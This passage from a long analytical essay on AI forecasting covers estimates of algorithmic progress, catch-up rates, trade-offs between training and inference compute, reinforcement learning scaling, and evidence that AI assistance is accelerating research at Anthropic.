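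```
halving every 14 months: 2^(12/14) ≈ 1.8× a year
halving every 8 months:  2^(12/8)  ≈ 2.8× a year
halving every 5 months:  2^(12/5)  ≈ 5.3× a year
```

This is the source of the commonly quoted figure of 3× a year. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

Ho and a different group of colleagues returned to the problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using benchmark scores. A single benchmark is useful only for a few months or years before models get nearly everything right. The paper therefore estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, using overlapping benchmarks to compare models that never took the same one. Comparing these abilities with training compute shows how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for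 AI benchmarks*, a plain account of the same work, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

The sixfold estimate is just outside the older study's interval, but the two studies measure different things, because test scores include the effects of reinforcement learning. Compute has also grown over time, which makes it hard to separate its effect on the models statistically from the effect of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

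### Catching up with an existing model

The fastest estimates measure how quickly other developers match an existing capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published one such estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines shows the compute needed to reach a given score falling by nearly 60× a year between 2023 and 2025, while the median line shows it falling by 16× a year.

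The individual lines vary widely. The compute needed fell 8.6× a year at a score of 20 and about 30,000× a year at 45, though the latter estimate is based on six models released within seven months. The author expected a 20× reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, the next one will look like a large algorithmic improvement. When the author removed both models, the average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim.

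Other objections were stronger. Later developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason for longer before they answer, so some of the computation has moved from training to inference. The critic still thought 3× was too low for catching up. He or she declined the author's offer to bet on the forecast, but predicted that the training compute needed for a score of 65 would fall 13-fold in a year, from 3.8 × 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The author also considered this quite likely.

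The two sides roughly agree that catching up is several times faster than 3× a year, at least as benchmarks measure it. Unlike a pioneer, a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know something about how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. These advantages matter a lot to the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

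None of this helps anyone reach an ability for the first time. Applying 20× a year to the requirement of 10^28 FLOP would reduce it to 3 × 10^21 in five years, a hundredth of what was used to train GPT-3. But distillation requires a model that already exists. Forecasters can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon other developers could reproduce a system once somebody has built it.

To forecast when advanced AI will first arrive, a forecaster needs the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, which is harder to observe. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain in effective compute between two models as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Usually nobody has tried this. Researchers can instead train a series of small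 models with the old methods and extrapolate, but the estimate is only as reliable as the scaling law they use.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | to 2025 | about 6× |
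| MIRI | Benchmark index, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

### Data and scale

"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for what these studies measure. They attribute to algorithms all progress that compute doesn't explain, and Epoch AI thinks most of it could come from better data. Patel and Han likewise credit data for most of the recent progress in pretraining.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum reply, compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher matched them on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind had followed the mistaken 2020 advice about model size and none of the three used distillation. Comparing these models by date alone would suggest that algorithms had got ten times worse in two years. The reply finds almost nothing in Gopher's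 published design that would account for the gap, which makes Gopher's training text a likely explanation.

Gains from data may not continue in the same way as gains from design, because developers can filter the same text only so many times and making new synthetic text itself takes compute.

Some gains also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time, which explained less than a factor of ten. Innovations from other papers that they hadn't tested accounted for less than another factor of ten.

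Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer around 2017 and 2018. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer is the design behind today's language models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage kept growing with compute. By extrapolating this trend to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws heavily on their work, also identifies the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text as an important step.

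Averaged over eleven years, algorithmic progress was less than 1.5× a year for small models and about 2.2× a year for large ones. Applying the rate for large models to a small one therefore overestimates its progress. The rate for large models is right for the largest training runs, but only while those runs keep growing, because part of the measured progress stops if training budgets stop rising. A forecast that slows the growth of compute but leaves the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged is therefore probably too optimistic.

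### Anthropic's claim about its own progress

Kaplan claimed in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His claim is worth taking seriously because companies can test old and new methods against each other, while outside researchers have to infer algorithmic gains from the models that companies release. The same day, his colleague McCandlish attributed a large part of the recent gains to more efficient training, which can make a model more capable with the same compute or less. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers his posts.

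The published rates only partly support them. Growth rates multiply, so the way to divide the credit is to compare logarithms:

```
algorithms' share = log(algorithmic gain) ÷ log(algorithmic gain × growth in training compute)

3× from algorithms, 5× from compute: 41%
6× from algorithms, 5× from compute: 53%
6× from algorithms, 3× from compute: 62%
```

If algorithms improve at the older rate of 3× a year, compute contributed more than algorithms did, as Ho and colleagues also concluded for the years up to 2023. At 6× a year, algorithms contributed only slightly more, assuming training compute grew as fast as it has across the industry. Algorithms would dominate only if they improve faster than 6× a year or if Anthropic's training runs have grown more slowly than the industry's. The second is plausible, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

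Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is compatible with better algorithms reducing the compute a model needs, if much of the compute goes into finding those algorithms. Better algorithms therefore don't imply that Anthropic could use fewer chips.

### The compute behind new ideas

Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 past innovations by adding up the training runs in each original paper. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, while training GPT-3, which uses the design, took nearly 8,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers only had to check that they worked.

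Barnett studied whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute. He found that a limit as low as GPT-2's training compute, or eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he examined. But the compute used per innovation, excluding those that needed almost no FLOP, rose 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). If that continues to 2028, the typical innovation in this group will take about 10^24 FLOP.

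These figures are far too low as estimates of the computing power a leading company uses for research. They cover only pretraining, and they exclude failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything companies keep secret. They aren't a minimum for developing the innovations either, because Barnett points out that researchers could probably have managed with less computing power.

Scale-dependent gains may make small experiments less informative. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new design improves efficiency by only 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4× in a run of 10^25. A researcher who could do only the small run might reasonably drop the idea. This is one reason to expect experiment compute to grow along with the largest training runs.

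### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute improves AI twice, once through larger training runs and again through the experiments that produce better algorithms:

```
time horizon depends on A × C
growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

A = algorithmic multiplier
C = training compute
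E = experiment compute
λ = how much extra experiments speed up discovery
β = how quickly new ideas get harder to find
```

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rates of A and C, and therefore of time horizons. A forecaster who slowed only the growth of training compute would miss the effect of slower growth in experiment compute.

The model requires a steady relation between compute and task length when the algorithms stay the same. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The relation was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, well below the fivefold increase in the LessWrong analysis described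 earlier. A smaller increase is expected because better algorithms no longer inflate the slope.

They also derived a rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5× a year. A rough calculation shows how. Time horizons were doubling every seven months, or about 3.3× a year. At their slope of 0.454, that growth requires 13.7 times as much effective compute each year (3.3^(1/0.454), using the unrounded growth rate). If training compute grew fourfold each year, better algorithms accounted for the remaining 3.4×.

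Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder targets because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

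Those dates assume the seven-month doubling time, and progress has been faster since, so they are probably too late with or without a slowdown. The estimated delays are more useful than the dates, if experiment compute is what limits research.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers contribute alongside compute, with two thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than before. But this version assumes that research labor grows at the rate of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6× a year. If AI systems do much of the research, the supply of labor can grow far faster, and the result no longer follows.

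### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI was already having this effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

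The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

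Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. The rest of the evidence is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

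Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, that training compute keeps growing 5× a year, and that algorithms had been contributing 6×:

```
before:                 6 × 5 = 30× effective compute a year
at 1.4 times the pace:  30^1.4 ≈ 117×, so algorithms give 117 ÷ 5 ≈ 23× a year
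at twice the pace:      30^2 = 900×,   so algorithms give 900 ÷ 5 = 180× a year
```

Using 180× in a long-term forecast would be rash, because it applies to one company over one year and to tasks that benchmarks can measure. Even so, both versions of METR's estimate imply algorithmic gains far above the historical rate, though the gains differ by a factor of eight.

### Who or what deserves the credit

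*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

If so, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubled pace. Since training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, in logarithmic terms. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor alone has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12×.

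Such reports deserve some suspicion. In July, when Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code, a note from METR (2026) pointed out that some of it might add nothing to the research, partly because writing code with AI is fun. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain would mean the company was indifferent between having its AI and having staff who, without AI, do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Its author considered that very unlikely for Mythos.

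Tadepalli questioned the 80% from another direction. METR had excluded training compute as the cause, but experiment compute is a separate input, and a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has every reason to buy more of it. He used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research:

```
software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

labor 3.5×, compute unchanged: 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2× the progress
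labor 2×, compute 2×:          2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2× the progress
```

If compute rises in step with labor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Multiplying labor's 55% by METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

His argument depends on Anthropic's incentives, and the spending figures offer some support. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year. If both figures count the same things, its quarterly spending more than doubled in four or five months, which is well above the long-run rate of about 4× a year. But the figures include the cost of serving customers, and most of the increase came too late to explain an acceleration that began in October 2025. Figures for Anthropic's research compute in each quarter since early 2025 would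 help.

Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and new chips. The extra experiments were worth running because AI had made researchers faster, so someone could credit AI with all of the resulting progress, including the part that came from new chips. But the division matters for a compute forecast. If Tadepalli is right, faster algorithmic progress comes with a growing demand for experiment compute, and a chip shortage would slow it down. If AI labor can produce most of the progress by itself, the compute requirement could fall quickly even with a fixed supply of chips.

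The extreme version of the second case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly finds better algorithms and uses them to become better at research, without needing more hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts as wildly divided on whether this would happen. Some expect years of progress within one year, while others expect limited compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to stop the loop.

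Forecasters often judge whether better algorithms could cause an intelligence explosion by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In the models that Davidson describes, a ratio above one leads to an explosion. Past data make the ratio look too high because some algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training. Training runs kept growing in the past, which increased those gains, but compute would stay nearly constant during an explosion.

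Davidson shows the size of the error with another invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent gain is 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×. The correction lowers the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter, which would reduce a ratio of 1.2 to 0.9.

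He expects the real correction to be small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. He has asked them to publish the comparison, which a company could make by training one model with its new methods and last year's compute.

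## Dividing compute between training and thinking time

Even after adjusting for better algorithms, a forecaster has a single number, the training FLOP that a given ability requires. That number described older models well enough because they answered almost immediately. Reasoning models such as o1 can use much more computation on hard questions than on easy ones, and they usually do better when they use more. A developer can therefore sometimes get the same result with less training by letting the model think for longer. Because different combinations of training and inference compute can now produce the same ability, the forecaster also needs to know how much more computation per answer makes up for ten times less training.

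### The exchange rate in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this rate for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations before each move, so he could give a trained network more thinking time by enlarging the tree. He took networks from different stages of training on the 9 × 9 board and ran them with trees of 1 to 512 positions.

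A network with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. But at this rate, expanding the search from 1 position to 512 could replace at most about a 200-fold increase in training, and for any one network the benefit of a larger search tree eventually levels off.

Jones had expected improving play through thinking time to take much less compute than improving it through training, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise. He was surprised that the two took such similar amounts.

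He also noticed that a player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The same thing would happen if each player drew one random number for each unit of its compute and the highest number won. A player with ten times as many draws would have 10 to 1 odds of winning, or a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this advantage as a yardstick for AI agents. If an agent gains less than that from ten times as many tokens on one long attempt, its user would do better to run ten fresh attempts and keep the best, provided someone can tell which is best.

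Search in Hex comes close to this yardstick. Jones found that players gained about 500 Elo points from each tenfold increase in training compute or fifteenfold increase in search compute, so a tenfold increase in search compute adds roughly 425 points.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI examined a wider range of techniques in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), including game search and generating many candidate programs. They concluded that using 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer could typically substitute for about a tenfold increase in training compute. Jones's figure of 15 is near the favorable end of that range. Extra computation per answer can replace even more training when correct answers are easy to recognize, because the model can then make a huge number of attempts.

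### Repeated attempts by language models

A language model can use extra computation either to reason at greater length or to make several attempts. The value of more attempts is easier to calculate:

```
chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 5%, k = 20:  1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%
```

To benefit fully from repeated attempts, the user needs a way to pick out a successful one, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Without one, the model can submit its most common answer. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero solved 71% of the problems from a mathematics competition with one attempt each, and 86.7% by taking the most common of 64 answers. This more than halved the error rate but used 64 times the computation.

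The formula is also easy to misuse. Forecasters who apply it to average benchmark scores will overestimate how much repeated attempts help. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another never, so its average success rate is 25%. Putting 25% into the formula with 20 attempts gives 99.7%, but the true average is 50%, because no number of attempts will solve the second problem.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, allowed for this by modeling how difficulty varies between problems. They added repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula and looked for the best model within two budgets:

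```
training:   6 × parameters × training tokens ≤ training budget
inference:  2 × parameters × attempts ≤ inference budget per token
```

A smaller model can make more attempts within the same inference budget. With 140 billion FLOP per token, a model with 70 billion parameters can make one attempt and a model with 7 billion can make ten. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formula to 106 models and found that the best design was much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, with far more training text per parameter. They then trained some such models, which did better than the Chinchilla designs at the same inference budgets. The advantage remained after further training on example answers.

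These results may not apply to frontier models. The models tested all had fewer than a billion parameters, none was a reasoning model, and the tasks were simple enough for models of that size.

To measure the exchange rate for reasoning models, a developer would have to train several of them with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then run each with several thinking times. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 isn't enough, because OpenAI changed both the training and the thinking time. Until a developer runs that experiment, a forecaster can use the range of 10 to 100, but it comes mostly from games and simpler models.

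### How much training is worth buying

Suppose that a developer can choose between two designs that give equally good answers. Design A takes 10^27 FLOP to train and 10^12 FLOP for every token it delivers to a user. Design B takes 10^26 FLOP to train but thinks for longer, so it uses 10^13 FLOP for every delivered token. They break even when the extra training for A equals the extra inference for B:

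```
10^27 + 10^12 × T = 10^26 + 10^13 × T
T = (9 × 10^26) ÷ (9 × 10^12) = 10^14 tokens
```

| Tokens delivered | Total for A, FLOP | Total for B, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.01 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^27 | 1.01 × 10^28 |

At 1,000 tokens per answer, 10^14 tokens is 100 billion answers. A company that wants to work on a few hard research problems should choose B, while one that runs a popular chatbot should probably choose A. If B needed 15 times as much thinking time as A, as in Hex, the break-even point would fall to about 6 × 10^13 tokens, and if it needed 100 times as much, to 9 × 10^12.

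A developer can usually also choose something in between. If the same exchange rate applies everywhere between the two designs, a little calculus gives the cheapest one:

```
training compute = log10(m) × lifetime inference compute

m = extra inference that replaces a tenfold increase in training

m = 10:   training = 1 × inference
m = 15:   training ≈ 1.2 × inference
m = 100:  training = 2 × inference
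```

With m = 10 and 10^14 tokens to deliver, the best design takes about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the same amount to run. The total is about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half the total for A or B. If the developer expects a hundred times as much use, it should use ten times as much compute for training.

In practice, a FLOP of inference can cost more or less than a FLOP of training, depending on how busy the chips are. Developers also have to pay for training before they know how many people will use the model, and they may replace it within months. Some users won't wait for a model to think, although running attempts in parallel can shorten the wait.

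The exchange rate can also change the date when advanced AI first becomes possible. Suppose a system requires 10^28 FLOP of training with an ordinary thinking budget, and its developer is willing to use 100 times as much computation per answer. At an exchange rate of 15, the training requirement falls about fiftyfold, to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the estimate for Grok 4. At an exchange rate of 100, it falls only tenfold, to 10^27. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach 10^27 in about five months and 10^28 in almost two years.

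The first systems might therefore be very expensive to run, and their developers might reserve them for work valuable enough to justify the cost. On some tasks, extra thinking won't make up for missing training. If a model has no real chance of solving a problem, repeated attempts won't help.

### Reinforcement learning as a third place to spend

A developer can also spend more on reinforcement learning, which makes long reasoning more useful. The base model behind R1-Zero solved 15.6% of a set of competition problems before reinforcement learning and 71% afterward.

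Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how such gains grow with compute. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments and found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

```
success rate = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R = success rate before reinforcement learning
A = ceiling that more compute approaches
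C = reinforcement learning compute
M = compute that gives half of the possible gain
B = steepness of the curve
```

If B is 1, a developer who uses a tenth of M gets 9% of the possible gain. Increasing compute tenfold raises this to 50%, another tenfold increase raises it to 91%, and a third raises it to 99%. The same tenfold increase can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the developer starts on the curve.

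Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a training run to predict its later results, and the predictions held up in a run of 100,000 chip-hours. They found that some design choices raise the performance ceiling, while others only change how quickly a model approaches it. A larger model had a higher ceiling and passed a smaller model's final result using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so developers still have a reason to invest in pretraining.

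The ceiling applies to one training recipe and one kind of problem, and a success rate can't exceed 100%. A developer who reaches the ceiling can move on to harder problems or improve the recipe. The curves can help plan a particular run, but they don't show the limit of what reinforcement learning can eventually do.

Toby Ord is more pessimistic. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, one for reinforcement learning compute and one for thinking time. For the same improvement on a mathematics test, reinforcement learning needed about twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord then assumed, partly from Jones's result, that 1,000 times as much thinking time is worth about 100 times as much training:

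```
100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× thinking time ≈ 1,000,000× reinforcement learning
```

A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is roughly the step from one numbered GPT generation to the next. If Ord is right, developers can't take many such steps through reinforcement learning alone.

Ord also attributes the low yield to how little feedback reinforcement learning provides. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write many thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

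Ord's figure of a million depends heavily on the two slopes he combined. With Jones's own exchange rate of 15, a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to 225 times as much thinking, rather than 1,000. Doubling the orders of magnitude then gives about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is still a large increase but a twentieth of Ord's estimate. The other slope comes from a single model on a single test, and developers have had time to improve their methods since that test.

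The argument about information doesn't settle the question either, because one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than thousands of bits about an author's choice of words. If pretraining has already given the model most of the relevant knowledge, a small amount of feedback can also change how it uses that knowledge.

Ord's argument is more convincing about what happens after the early gains. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, developers could increase it tenfold with little extra compute. A tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute if reinforcement learning starts at 10% of pretraining, but from 2 to 11 times if the two start out equal. By xAI's account, Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in 2025. Further growth in reinforcement learning therefore has to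 come mostly from larger budgets, better chips or more efficient methods.

### Gains without a lower loss

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or longer thinking, so a model can become much more capable while its loss stays the same. Kaplan gives several examples from OpenAI, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

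| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI gained 10 points by building the larger GPT-4.5 and 15.5 points by turning GPT-4o, or a very similar model, into o1. The conversion to o1 probably added less than 10% to training compute. Much of its gain came from letting o1 reason before answering, which uses more compute for every answer, so the table doesn't show how much reinforcement learning would achieve alone.

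If lowering loss by 0.028 adds 10 points, as it did for GPT-4.5, matching o3 through pretraining alone would have required a loss of about 0.842. At the rate of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain measured before 2026, reaching that loss from GPT-4o would have taken nearly three years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. The comparison relies on a single pair of models, though Epoch AI's public index shows a similar pattern, with scores of about 128 for GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3.

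The gains continued after o3. On the public index, scores rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 152 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or 9.5 points a year, although the two models' losses were about the same. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If the change in how OpenAI split text into tokens distorted the loss figures, some of the gain came from pretraining.

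Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), estimated the same effect across companies. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of the base model behind each one. He then predicted their scores on the public index from two things, the loss and the release date:

```
gain at a fixed loss:               6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0)
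gain of the best open-weight model: 13.3 points a year

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%)
```

Models with the same loss were therefore improving about half as fast as the best open-weight models. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text rather than code. This is some evidence against Ord's worry that measuring loss on code is misleading because newer models train on more of it, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

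The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those eighteen months, including more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, training on other models' outputs, and tuning for benchmarks. The study therefore can't show how many FLOP the extra gains required. Ivanov is also unsure whether the 52% applies to the leading closed models.

The estimate could be too low if developers shifted their efforts away from pretraining. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining loss alone would lead companies to scale up reinforcement learning instead. Even Pachocki, who proposed limits based on loss, lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

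A forecaster who assumes an ability will arrive only when models reach a particular loss may therefore expect it too late. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models would need about three years to reach an ability 20 index points away at a constant loss. They would need a year and a half if pretraining also kept improving at its recent rate.

### The faster growth since 2024

The best models began improving faster around when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Its statistical search for a change in the index's slope found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and a similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October.

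The April date doesn't fit the simplest explanation well, because the first reasoning models came out in September. An estimated breakpoint in noisy data can easily be off by a few months. Alternatively, better data or other improvements in training may have already sped things up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the future growth rate remains uncertain.

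The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have probably done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasters should be reluctant to assume the same speedup for work that is hard to check, such as managing people.

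Growth did not return to its old rate after o1, as it should have if reasoning had brought only a one-time jump. On the public index, the best score rose from about 142 for o1 in December 2024 to 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or nearly 13 points a year. That is about twice the rate for models without reasoning, even though the calculation leaves out the jump to o1.

The faster growth could still be temporary if it came from reinforcement learning compute catching up with pretraining compute. In that case, growth should slow within a year or two of the catch-up, which xAI seems to have reached by mid-2025.

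Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly in late 2026 and becoming harder to measure. This rapid progress is only weak evidence against the catch-up explanation, because pretraining also started improving again in 2026 and AI was by then helping with the research. Either could have hidden a fall in the returns to reinforcement learning.

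The change also seems less like a general law if, as nostalgebraist suspects, OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, at different times, by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning. In that case, other developers may still double their pace this way, but there would be no reason to expect the leaders to do so again.

The assumed annual growth in the index can easily matter more than the exchange rate between training and thinking. An ability 30 index points away would take about two years to reach at 14 points a year and five years at 6. If the faster rate lasted one more year before growth fell back to 6, reaching it would take about three years and eight months.

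## Turning the requirement into demand

A developer trains a system once, but people may then want to run a great many copies of it. Demand depends on how many copies they want and how much computing power each one takes, which is about as uncertain as the training requirement. Suppose a data center has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each doing 10^15 FLOP/s, and an AI worker needs as much computing power as a brain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain gives very different workforces:

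| Computing power per worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 150 million |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 15,000 |

The same data center could run an AI workforce roughly the size of America's or a small town's. Forecasters can narrow this range by looking at existing models, at least for the kinds of work those models can already do.

### From tokens to workers

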